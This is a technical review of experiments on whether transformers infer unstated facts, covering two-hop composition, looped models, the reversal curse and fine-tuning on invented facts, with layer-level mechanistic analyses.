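In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the grokking experiment with φ = 7.2. Long after the same late rise in accuracy, their model improved again and began to use facts it had never seen in combination. It used them as the first step of a chain but never learned to use them as the second.

To test whether the model had just not seen those facts often enough, the researchers chose some facts and removed every combined statement that used them as a second step. The model still saw them on their own and as first steps. It failed the questions that needed them as second steps, while its performance on other questions did not change. Seeing a fact used as a first step evidently did not teach the model to use it as a second step.

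They also stopped partway through training and sorted facts by how often each had appeared in the text as a second step. The more often a fact had appeared this way, the more accurately the model answered new questions that ended with it. This count distinguishes one held-out fact from another within a single model, which φ can't do.

A model trained only on combined statements, without any single facts, still learned to answer new combinations, though it took longer. When the researchers removed only some single facts and kept the combined statements built on them, the model could supply the missing facts. In Ann's graph, this would mean working out that her employer is Orbis from statements about her employer's founder and city. The training text still included other single facts leading to the same entities, which probably made the inference possible. This result is one of the closest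 to the hoped-for case, in which a model recovers a missing truth from the truths connected to it.

The share of facts that appeared in combined statements also mattered. At 80%, the model learned to use the other 20% as first steps, but at 50% or 30% it did not. Ye and colleagues consider a high share realistic because they expect combined statements to outnumber isolated facts in ordinary text. They offer no count to support this, and the ratio of about 0.5 that Abramov and colleagues found for 2WikiMultiHopQA suggests the opposite.

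*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the experiment with the same φ and sorts the test questions into four sets, according to whether only the first fact, only the second, both or neither had appeared in combined statements in the training text. After 3.5 million training steps, the model answered practically every question correctly when both facts had appeared in such statements, and over 80% when only the second had. When the second fact had not, it answered almost none correctly, whether or not the first had.

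### How the layers divide the work

The same paper traces this failure through the model's eight layers, which divide the two lookups as in the grokking experiment. A transformer keeps a separate internal state for each token and updates every state at each layer. When the input is "Ann", "employer" and "based in", the state at "employer" represents Orbis by the fifth layer. From the sixth layer on, the state at "based in" draws on the state at "employer" and comes to represent Oslo.

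Training on the single fact doesn't prepare the later layers for this. Given "Orbis" and "based in", the early layers retrieve Oslo, and the later layers only pass it to the output. The model can then recall the fact perfectly while storing it only in its early layers. A combined statement that ends with the same fact forces the later layers to learn it too.

Three tests support this account. In the patching test, a form of causal tracing, the researchers might, for instance, take the state for Orbis that "Ben's employer" produces and insert it into the question about Ann's employer. If the model still answers "Oslo", both contexts must lead to much the same internal representation of Orbis. Early in training, such swaps usually failed. They began to work when the model learned to answer new combinations. Swaps that used states from facts seen only singly began to work later, when the model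 learned to use those facts as first steps. Random noise in the same place ruined the answer, so the model was not just ignoring the inserted state. This explains why the first fact can be one seen only singly. Any fact that leads to Orbis eventually produces the same internal representation, which the later layers can already use to reach the answer.

The linearity test measures how much computation the later layers do. It fits a formula, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, to predict the model's final state from its state at the fifth layer. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the later layers only convert an answer into the right form for output. It was much worse for two-hop questions, where those layers must also bring in information from another token.

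In the third test, the researchers blocked some layers from reading the earlier token they might need. Blocking the last three layers barely changed accuracy on single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

If this diagnosis is right, teaching the missing facts to the later layers should repair the failure without any new combined statements. The researchers fed the 2,000 facts directly to those layers, as internal states instead of words. They trained the model on them for 7,750 steps, alternating with ordinary training. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had been failing. This is stronger evidence than the other tests provide, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

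### Teaching the second step without combined statements

A simpler change to the training text can have a similar effect. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an ordinary transformer on a small, dense world of 200 entities (φ = 12.6). They presented each single fact a second time with a filler token, which put its relation in the position of the second relation in a chain. The model eventually answered every question that chained two facts it had seen only singly, whereas without the extra copies it answered almost none.

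The copies worked only if they included facts that also appeared in combined statements. Without those, the model again failed to chain the facts it had seen only singly, apparently because it needed familiar facts to connect the new format with what it had learned about chaining. When the researchers copied only some of the facts seen singly, the model improved only partially. When they removed all combined statements, it could not chain any facts.

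A fact doesn't strictly have to appear in a combined statement, contrary to what Karmim and colleagues concluded. It can be enough for the model to practise the fact in the second position, provided it learns from other examples how to chain facts. But this method relies on a rigid format in which every step has a fixed place. The biographies in Karmim and colleagues' study listed attributes in shuffled order, so the same fact appeared at many positions, but this did not help the model with people who appeared only in single facts.

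Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added statements that each bridge entity is itself, such as "Orbis is Orbis", instead of combined statements. Without these, nothing in the data leads a small model trained from scratch to treat Orbis as an answer and Orbis as the subject of a question as the same thing. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can't chain facts without such identity statements.

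With these statements, models answered two-hop questions they had not been trained on. But Lin and colleagues found that the models were taking a shortcut, associating the subject directly with the answer instead of looking up one fact and then the other. Accuracy was nearly perfect when each subject belonged to one chain and fell steadily as the number of chains per subject rose to nine. The shortcut therefore works worst where facts are most interconnected. Venuto and Venuto tried the same statements in their denser world, again without combined statements, and the model did not learn to chain facts.

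### Looped models

If the problem is that later layers lack facts stored in the early ones, another remedy is to use the same layers for both steps. Looped models, like those He and colleagues trained, do this. The first pass through the layers can find Orbis, and the second can look up where Orbis is based, using the same stored fact the model would use if asked only that question.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer model that ran its layers twice with an ordinary eight-layer model, which needs the same amount of computation. Both found the bridge entity when the facts had never appeared in combination, but only the looped model went on to find the answer. It became reliable after about 7,000 passes through the training data, compared with about 2,000 for a version that ran its layers four times.

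*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar repair, including with real facts from Wikidata5M. The looped-model figures below are for a GPT-style design.

| Facts that had appeared in combined statements | Ordinary model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
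| First only | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

In these experiments, most facts in the graph appeared in combination with others. The few that never did were scattered among them, and the text stated about seven consequences per atomic fact. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using two separate graphs of equal size and including statements that combined facts for only one of them. A looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that graph but only 8.3% about the other.

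The first pass identified the right bridge almost every time in both graphs, so it was not at fault. But the internal state it produced only loosely resembled the entity's embedding, the form in which the layers normally receive an entity at the start of a question. When Fu and colleagues mixed the state in equal parts with the embedding of the entity it most strongly indicated, accuracy on both graphs rose to nearly 100% without further training. They then built this correction into a new design, DiscoLoop, and report near-perfect accuracy.

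### Training on every word

These repairs have a weakness that most of the experiments could not reveal, because Wang, Ye, Fu and their colleagues trained their models to predict only the answer at the end of each statement. A language model learns to predict every token, including many that can't be known in advance. After "Ann's employer's", for example, the next word might be "founder" or "city", and the model must learn how often each occurs.

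*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* compares the two kinds of training on the two-graph task. An ordinary eight-layer model, a plain looped model and DiscoLoop all failed on the graph without combined statements, and their accuracy never exceeded 1.2% under either kind of training. DiscoLoop's failure contradicts the earlier report. Across 32 runs, including some in the original format, it reached the answers to its training questions in the first pass and copied them in the second, so it never learned to chain facts. When the researchers prevented this copying in the original format, accuracy rose to 97% in one run and 100% in another. They could not determine what had prevented the copying in the original experiments.

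They then designed their own looped models, called Baton, which feed the bridge into the second pass as an embedding. The version that was most stable under both kinds of training reached an average peak accuracy of 99% when trained only on answers, and stayed there. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, with the six runs ending between 14% and 86%.

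During the decline, the model still recalled every individual fact about the second graph and nearly always found the right bridge. Giving it the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The loss therefore occurred in the second step, after the model had found what it needed to look up.

One possible cause is that the model learned accidental patterns in its training text, such as which relations happened to follow which names. The researchers removed these patterns by training the model to predict all the relations that could come next with equal probability, instead of the one in the text. Average peak accuracy rose to 93%, but the decline remained. It disappeared when they also trained the model to predict only the answer in each combined statement. Learning to predict the other words in these statements apparently damages the second step for facts outside them,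 but the researchers don't know how.

This makes it uncertain how much looped designs would help in ordinary pretraining. The models had only about 3.4 million parameters, and every sentence followed one of two fixed patterns, so the effect may not appear in larger models trained on varied text. The experiment does show that a model can learn to use a fact in a chain and later lose that ability while still remembering the fact.

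### Exposure compared with density

In ordinary models, accuracy on held-out facts ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, depending mainly on whether training had included examples that used the second fact as a second step. Density can't explain this range, because the number of links per entity would predict about the same accuracy for every held-out fact. A particular fact's exposure in that role is therefore the better predictor here. But none of these studies varied density and exposure independently, so they don't show that density has no effect.

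Links do influence what a model learns. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also found that entities with more neighbours in common tended to have more similar internal representations, but this similarity did not make their facts available for the second step.

In ordinary text the two measures are likely to rise together, because a fact can be the second step in a chain only if another fact leads to its subject. Two facts lead to Orbis, so its location can complete a chain that starts with Ann or with Ben. No fact in the graph leads to Ann, so her home city can never be a second step. When more facts lead to a subject, writers have more opportunities to use facts about it in combined statements, though they may not take them. A study that counted only links could find that well-connected facts support more inferences, when the real cause was that people had already written down some of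 the combinations.

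## Reversal tests: facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned two facts can still fail a two-hop question that combines them if no training example used one of them as the second step. A reversal test involves only one fact. "Orbis's founder is Dana" and "Dana is the founder of Orbis" entail each other, so no two truths could be more closely connected logically. If logical connection were enough for a model to infer an untrained truth, any model that had learned one of these sentences would succeed on the other.

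### The first tests

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote three sets of 30 facts, with each fact in 30 wordings. One set put the name before the description, and another put it after. The third gave both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed. They then asked about the first two sets in new wordings and in both directions. The largest model scored as follows.

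| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.)

For facts learned name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so the score of zero did not hide partial success. Larger models and a bigger data set didn't help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling facts from training, not in understanding reversal.

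The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. This gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and its later training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

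### Recent models

The gap is now much smaller on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question is the entity that comes second in the Wikipedia passage, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes first. For each model, the paper counted only facts that the model could supply when shown the original passage up to the answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. When it could reason first, the gap fell from nine percentage points to two.

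In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But the models may have used only the direction they learned. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model given "Oasis" as an option can recall where Oasis first played. Written reasoning might help in the same way, by producing candidates for the model to check.

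Nor do these results show that newer models infer reversals, since other pages may state the same facts in the other order. Controlled training is more informative. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, a recent open model with 4 billion parameters, on statements that gave a parent and then the child. It answered 99% of questions in that direction and 3% in the other. (Answers could be at most 32 tokens long, which left little room for reasoning.)

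### Why training on "A is B" teaches only one direction

Jeon and colleagues analyse next-token training in the smallest case, a sentence of two tokens. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of four names: Orbis, Dana, Lumen and Erik. It keeps a table of scores, with a column for each input name and a row for each name it might predict. All scores start at zero, so every name has a probability of 25% whatever the input. The model then trains on "Orbis Dana", which stands for the fact about the founder.

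1. The model reads "Orbis", looks up the Orbis column and gives "Dana" a probability of 25%.
2. The next token is in fact "Dana". Training raises Dana's score in the Orbis column in proportion to the shortfall, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers the other three scores in proportion to their probabilities, 0.25 each.
3. If the scores change by exactly these amounts, the probability of "Dana" after "Orbis" rises to e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 48%.
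4. The Dana column stays at zero. The model had not yet read "Dana" when it made its prediction, so the size of its error didn't depend on that column.

If L is the error, Y(b, a) the score for predicting b after reading a, and p the current probability of "Dana" after "Orbis", then

∂L/∂Y(Dana, Orbis) = −(1 − p), but ∂L/∂Y(c, Dana) = 0 for every name c.

With more training, the first probability approaches 100%, while the probability of "Orbis" after "Dana" remains 25%, the same as for any other name. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found. A longer sentence wouldn't help, because the Dana column would learn to predict whatever follows "Dana", such as a full stop.

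Real models have many layers and share parameters between words, so learning one direction could affect the other. The argument shows only that nothing in the training requires this effect. Berglund and colleagues point out that a good learner would still learn to infer "B is A" from "A is B", because texts that say one often say the other. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled tests with knowledge graphs in which word order, rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations, caused the failures. Training on both orders largely removed the failures.

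### Binding a name to one thing

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that a model can learn the general rule from enough examples, under conditions that ordinary text doesn't meet. They invented thousands of entities and six pairs of inverse relations. For five-eighths of the entities, the training data gave every fact in both directions. For the rest, it gave each fact in one direction, and the researchers tested the model on the other.

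Standard transformers learned to reverse facts when each entity was a single symbol with its own embedding. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where a model scores 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Accuracy was 0.0% when the researchers instead gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname, with each part shared among ten entities.

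Wang and Sun propose two causes, both of which they describe as failures of binding, the joining of scattered information into one concept. A model forms a representation of Dana in its early layers when it reads her name, and another in its late layers when it is about to produce the name, and nothing makes it treat the two as the same person. Also, learning about one person disturbs what the model holds about others with similar names. If a and b are the representations of two people, one training step changes a by

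Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where η is the step size and α and β are the patterns of activity that the two names produce in the layer below. The first term is the correction that a needs. The second is a correction meant for b, and it disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap. So a fact about Dana Holm slightly alters what the model holds about Dana Berg.

To address the first cause, they built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. It could reverse facts, though less well as they added layers or let more entities share each part of a name. Adding a special memory layer, which in effect gives every name its own slot, considerably improved the model's ability to reverse facts. The same layer did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that addressing the second cause helps only after the first has been addressed. Wang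 and Sun acknowledge that their design depends on knowing in advance where the model represents entities, and that the memory layer would hinder learning if one thing had two names.

Other inferences also depend on reversal. A model that learns "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" can add 5 and 3, but must then reverse the last statement to conclude that Z equals 8. The repaired model solved chains of such problems spread over as many as 6,500 facts, and did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts.

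### Adding statements that carry no information

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used an ordinary model and changed only its training text. They added identity statements ("Orbis is Orbis"), which Lin and colleagues had tried for two-hop questions. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about 100 invented couples that always gave the wife and asked for the husband. When given the husband and asked for the wife, the model scored close to zero without the identity statements and about 50% with them.

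A simplified version of their proof, with one couple and no relation words, shows how statements that contain no information can have this effect. The model again stores a table of scores.

| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "Alice" | 1 (identity) | x |
| Predicts "Bob" | 1 (Alice's husband is Bob) | 1 (identity) |

No training sentence determines x, the score for the reversal. But in the simplified transformer that Ma and colleagues study, training tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which is low when a table has a simple pattern. Without the identity statements, the two entries for those statements are 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0. With them, the norm is √(5 − 2x + x²) for x up to 1 and is smallest at x = 1, so training tends to fill in the missing entry. Alice and Bob then have equal scores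 as candidates for Bob's wife. The full proof uses the relation words to break this tie, assuming that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite embeddings.

The tie was a practical problem in the real model, which early in training almost always answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The wording also mattered. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all, and reaching the 50% required "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with six copies of each forward fact. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% for three-token names. It rose from 12% to 55% as weight decay increased from 0.15 to 0.30, then fell at higher values.

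The couples and the logic were the same with or without the extra sentences, so logical connection can't explain the rise from zero to 50%. The successful wording does train the model to answer a "wife" question with Alice's name. But no training sentence named Bob when asking for his wife, so this is the best case so far of an ordinary language model inferring a reversal.

### Training a model to fill in blanks

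A more direct repair is to train the model to predict in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on every text twice, once in its normal order and once backwards, with names left intact. Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model, also learn to predict in both directions, because they are trained to restore randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides. If "Orbis" is hidden in "Orbis's founder is Dana", the model has to recover it from "Dana".

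Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, along with three next-token models, on facts stated in one direction. The table gives results for T-REx, a collection of facts about named entities, and for the parent-and-child facts.

| Model | Training | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reverse | Parent and child, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Filling blanks | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
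| Dream 7B | Filling blanks | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next token | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next token | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next token | 100% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Filling blanks doesn't fully explain this. The model practises filling a blank that comes before "Dana", but the reverse question puts the blank after "Dana". Jeon and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, the contribution of "Dana" to predicting "Orbis" is α × Y(Orbis, Dana), where Y is a stored score that is independent of the words' positions and α is the position-dependent attention from the blank to "Dana". They tested this by changing how the model records word order. When position affected both attention and the stored information, reverse accuracy was 11.5%. With two methods in which position affects only attention, it was 43.1% and 99.8%.

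Other work finds that diffusion models still have reversal failures. *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model collapsed on direct reversal questions, and attributes this partly to names that the model has to restore one token at a time. Long names also hurt performance in experiments by Wang and Sun and by Ma and colleagues. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concludes that reading in both directions reduces reversal failures but does not eliminate them.

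### Two directions, two entries

When a model trained to fill in blanks reverses a fact, it may not be inferring anything. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared next-token training with two kinds of masked training. One was the method used to train BERT, an older Google model. The other gave an ordinary model a sentence with gaps and trained it to predict the full sentence. In the simplest data set, the models saw 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. Next-token training still scored near zero on the missing reversals, while the masked methods scored 100% and 99.5%. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the masked methods scored 86.4% and 45.0%.

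The researchers then repeated the masked training but never hid the source entity, which comes first in the forward fact and is the answer to the reverse question. Accuracy fell to 0% on every data set where they could run this test. The models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict its source. This was not always enough, since the BERT-style model did reliably well only when training hid both entities.

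The next-token result also counts against a simple threshold, in which models infer unstated consequences once the training text states a certain share of them. The next-token model failed the reversal test even though its training text stated the reversals of 99% of the facts, while Wang and Sun's single-symbol models succeeded with a much smaller share.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the model stores a fact and its reverse together. They compared its internal states just before it answered the forward and reverse questions. The two states were far apart, and a linear classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. This suggests that the model stores the two directions separately. However, the comparison covered only 20 facts, and some distance is expected when the model is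 about to produce different names. A linear classifier could also miss a nonlinear link between the two directions.

The shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe is compatible with this, because it is shared between two word orders, not two directions of recall. Their model still needs one score for going from Orbis to Dana and another for going from Dana to Orbis, and masked training provides both. On either account, the model learns to recall in the second direction largely by being trained on it.

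### When a reversal is valid

"Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" can be reversed because only one person fits the description, unlike "Dana is an engineer". Most relations also need a different word in reverse. "Orbis's founder is Dana" becomes "Dana founded Orbis", not "Dana's founder is Orbis". Jeon and colleagues therefore define the task as getting from A R B to B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation R.

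Even a proper inverse may have more than one answer. Ann and Ben both work for Orbis, so "Who works for Orbis?" has two correct answers. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) measures this ambiguity with random strings in which K inputs share each output. The forward direction has no uncertainty, while the reverse has log₂ K bits, which is one bit for Orbis's two employees. A model that answers "Ann" half the time and "Ben" the other half has fully learned the reverse mapping, but it would score 50% on a test that accepts only "Ann".

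This may affect the celebrity test a little. A parent can have several children, and there may be several women called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, whereas "Tom Cruise" obviously means the actor, so the 33% could exaggerate the failure. Ambiguity can't explain the near-zero scores on invented people, because Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person.

High reverse accuracy is a good result only if the model also rejects invalid reversals. If everyone at Orbis lives in Oslo, it doesn't follow that everyone in Oslo works at Orbis. A model that reversed every fact would be worse than one that reversed none. Jeon and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover how a model learns which reversals are valid.

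### Famous facts

Models answer many questions about famous people in both directions, probably because their training text states these facts both ways, not because they infer one direction from the other. A biography may say that Tereshkova was the first woman in space and begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Tereshkova". A model trained on this text is trained in both directions, so it can answer either question without inference. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this kind of repetition hides reversal failures in large models.

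Rarer facts fit this explanation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the failure persists after training on trillions of tokens because most facts appear only a few times, even in very large datasets. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) found that Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, answered only about 5% of backward questions. It suggests that even these correct answers may come from text that already stated the facts in reverse. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) traces models' unequal treatment of equivalent statements to how often the subject and the object each appear in the pretraining data.

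Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered correctly in both directions. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth. Repetition in training text would produce such a gap, but page visits are a rough guide to how often a fact appears there, and popular facts may be easier to recall for other reasons.

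To tell whether a model inferred a fact or repeated it, a researcher would have to find real facts that the pretraining text states in only one order. Berglund and colleagues propose searching for them in open data sets where others have already located every mention of an entity. Counting how often two names appear together would not be enough, because the count is the same whichever name comes first.

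## Fine-tuning tests: new facts taught to trained models

Researchers can fine-tune a large trained model on invented facts to see whether it infers their consequences. Unlike a model trained from scratch only on invented facts, it has already learned English, geography and much more.

In most of these tests, researchers train the model on many rewordings of each invented fact and check that it can recall the fact. Then they ask about something that follows from the fact, with none of the facts in the prompt, and compare the model's accuracy with chance. They can invent every fact the inference needs or only one. If they teach the model only that Ann lives in Oslo and ask which country she lives in, the model has to combine the new fact with one it learned earlier, that Oslo is in Norway.

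### Early results

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested whether a model would act on a description it had learned. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 1 on descriptions of them, for example that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. They then asked the models for Pangolin's reply to an ordinary question. The prompt didn't mention German, and the training data contained no replies by Pangolin.

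The models failed when each description appeared in only one wording. To separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and changed only the share that were paraphrases rather than exact copies. With no paraphrases, accuracy was about 0%, compared with 2% for a model without fine-tuning. When a tenth of the examples were paraphrases, accuracy was clearly above 2%. The full version of the experiment used 300 paraphrases of each description. Evidently, a model can store a sentence without being able to use the fact it states, and varied wording helps the model use that fact.

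The researchers also tried a two-step version. One document said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply. The models succeeded only partly, and larger ones did better.

Treutlein and colleagues set a harder problem, in which no single document contained the fact they were testing. In one of their five tasks, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and "City 50337", which was really Paris. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second leaves two candidates, and a third usually identifies it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not simply guess the answer from a nearby city. They then asked the model which city this was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model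 did consistently better than the baseline, which was how often it gave the same answers when asked about a different hidden city.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, without fine-tuning the model or letting it write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 then essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the location during training, not by recalling a few distances when they answered. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both attempted, but Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. In another task, the models failed completely on some of the hidden mathematical functions.

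This is one of the best examples of a large model recovering a truth from others that jointly imply it. A person with a globe could locate a place from three distances, but the models trained on about 5,000 statements for each hidden place. Treutlein and colleagues did not investigate how many a model needs, so their result shows that a model can infer an unstated fact from many links, but not how its chance of success depends on the number of links.

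### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the simplest chain, which links two facts. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the individual facts, in separate documents and in 30 wordings each.

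The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also answered the held-out two-hop questions with high accuracy when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four models performed at chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could measure the probability of each answer and found no sign of even partial success, since the right city was about as probable as a city taken from a different question.

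The experiments on models trained from scratch make this less surprising. The fine-tuning data contained 450 combined facts and 1,386 single ones, so φ was about 0.3, and most of the models that learned to chain facts from scratch needed a ratio many times higher. The fine-tuned models also saw the data only once, and the two open models were trained without weight decay, whereas the grokking experiments relied on long training and weight decay. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low to encourage chaining facts over memorizing answers. They add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text encourages chaining more.

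They then tried two repairs. One was to teach Llama the first facts by changing only its first 12 layers or so, and the second facts by changing only the next 12, because a fact stored only in the early layers can't serve as the second step of a chain. This didn't help. They had reason to expect that storage order wasn't the whole problem, because if facts landed in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%, not zero.

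The other attempted fix rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity, Hay, in its tenth layer when processing the question about Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the questions in its training data but not for new ones, and accuracy again stayed at chance.

Putting the two facts in the same document did help. Llama then answered some of the held-out questions without writing out steps. This changed neither the knowledge graph nor each entity's number of links (its degree), so co-occurrence, not degree, predicted the result in this comparison. However, the model may have used the usual co-occurrence shortcut and associated "Russ" directly with "Showing". When the researchers inserted facts about ten other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the right answer remained somewhat more probable than a random one.

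### One invented fact and one real one

The outcome changed when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements linking invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala". They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for instance who created Nadia's favourite language. They repeated this with 17 kinds of statement, including people's countries of birth, and 63 kinds of question.

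| What the model had to produce | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new fact (Nadia's favourite language) | over 99% |
| The real fact (who created Scala) | about 65% |
| The combination, without written steps | about 20% |

Assuming the model succeeded only where it knew the real fact, its latent composability was about 30%. The model was far from reliable, and its success varied a lot between subjects, but no text can have stated the answers. The training was also simpler than before, with no paraphrases and no two-hop examples. In preliminary runs, Balesni and colleagues found that neither the paraphrases nor the training settings explained the difference, and they leave its cause open.

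### How a model uses a new fact

Feng and colleagues, who study the same kind of mixed chain, propose that three kinds of parts work together inside the model, which they call "extractive structures". In their example, the model is asked about the language of John Doe's city. Upstream parts process the question and produce an internal representation of John Doe. Informative parts store the new fact, that he lives in Tokyo, and turn this representation into one of Tokyo. Downstream parts turn Tokyo into Japanese, using what the model had already learned.

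The three roles have definitions that researchers can test. Let R measure how strongly the original model favours the right answer, W_C be the original parameters of some component C, and W′_C be its parameters after fine-tuning. The informative score of C is

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R,

which is the improvement from giving the fine-tuned parameters to that component alone. A component scores highly as downstream if it keeps its old parameters but improves the answer when it receives input from fine-tuned layers. It scores highly as upstream if the answer comes to depend on it more once the later layers have been fine-tuned.

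Feng and colleagues calculated these scores for OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. The informative parts were mostly in the early and middle layers when the new fact was the first step, and mostly in the late layers when it was the second. For example, the new fact "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" is the second step in working out who is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

To check this, they repeated the fine-tuning while preventing some layers from changing. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is the top. A model that guessed at random would average about 9.5.

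| Layers that could not change | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly as long as some layers could change. With the first 24 layers fixed, it still recalled where John Doe lived but could hardly use this to work out his city's language. This agrees with the finding in small models that chaining two facts requires the second to be stored in the later layers. Ordinary fine-tuning appears to store a new fact in both early and late layers, which makes both kinds of inference possible, though only at certain learning rates (the size of each training adjustment).

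### Whether the bridge must already be well connected

Scala may have worked as a bridge when Hay did not because a bridge must already occur in many facts. Scala appears throughout the pretraining text, as the subject of some statements and the answer to others. Hay occurred in two single facts and at most one combined fact. If this explanation is right, the number of links an entity has would help predict which consequences of a new fact a model can infer.

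A competing explanation is that the model had already practised the real fact as a second step, because its pretraining text mentioned Scala's creator in roundabout ways. The mayor test counts against this as a full explanation. The fact that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo was new, so the model had never practised it as a second step, yet it usually ranked him near the top. What it already knew was the bridge, Tokyo, and the fact that leads there from the temple. (Ranking about 20 options is easier than producing a name, so the success may look greater than it was.)

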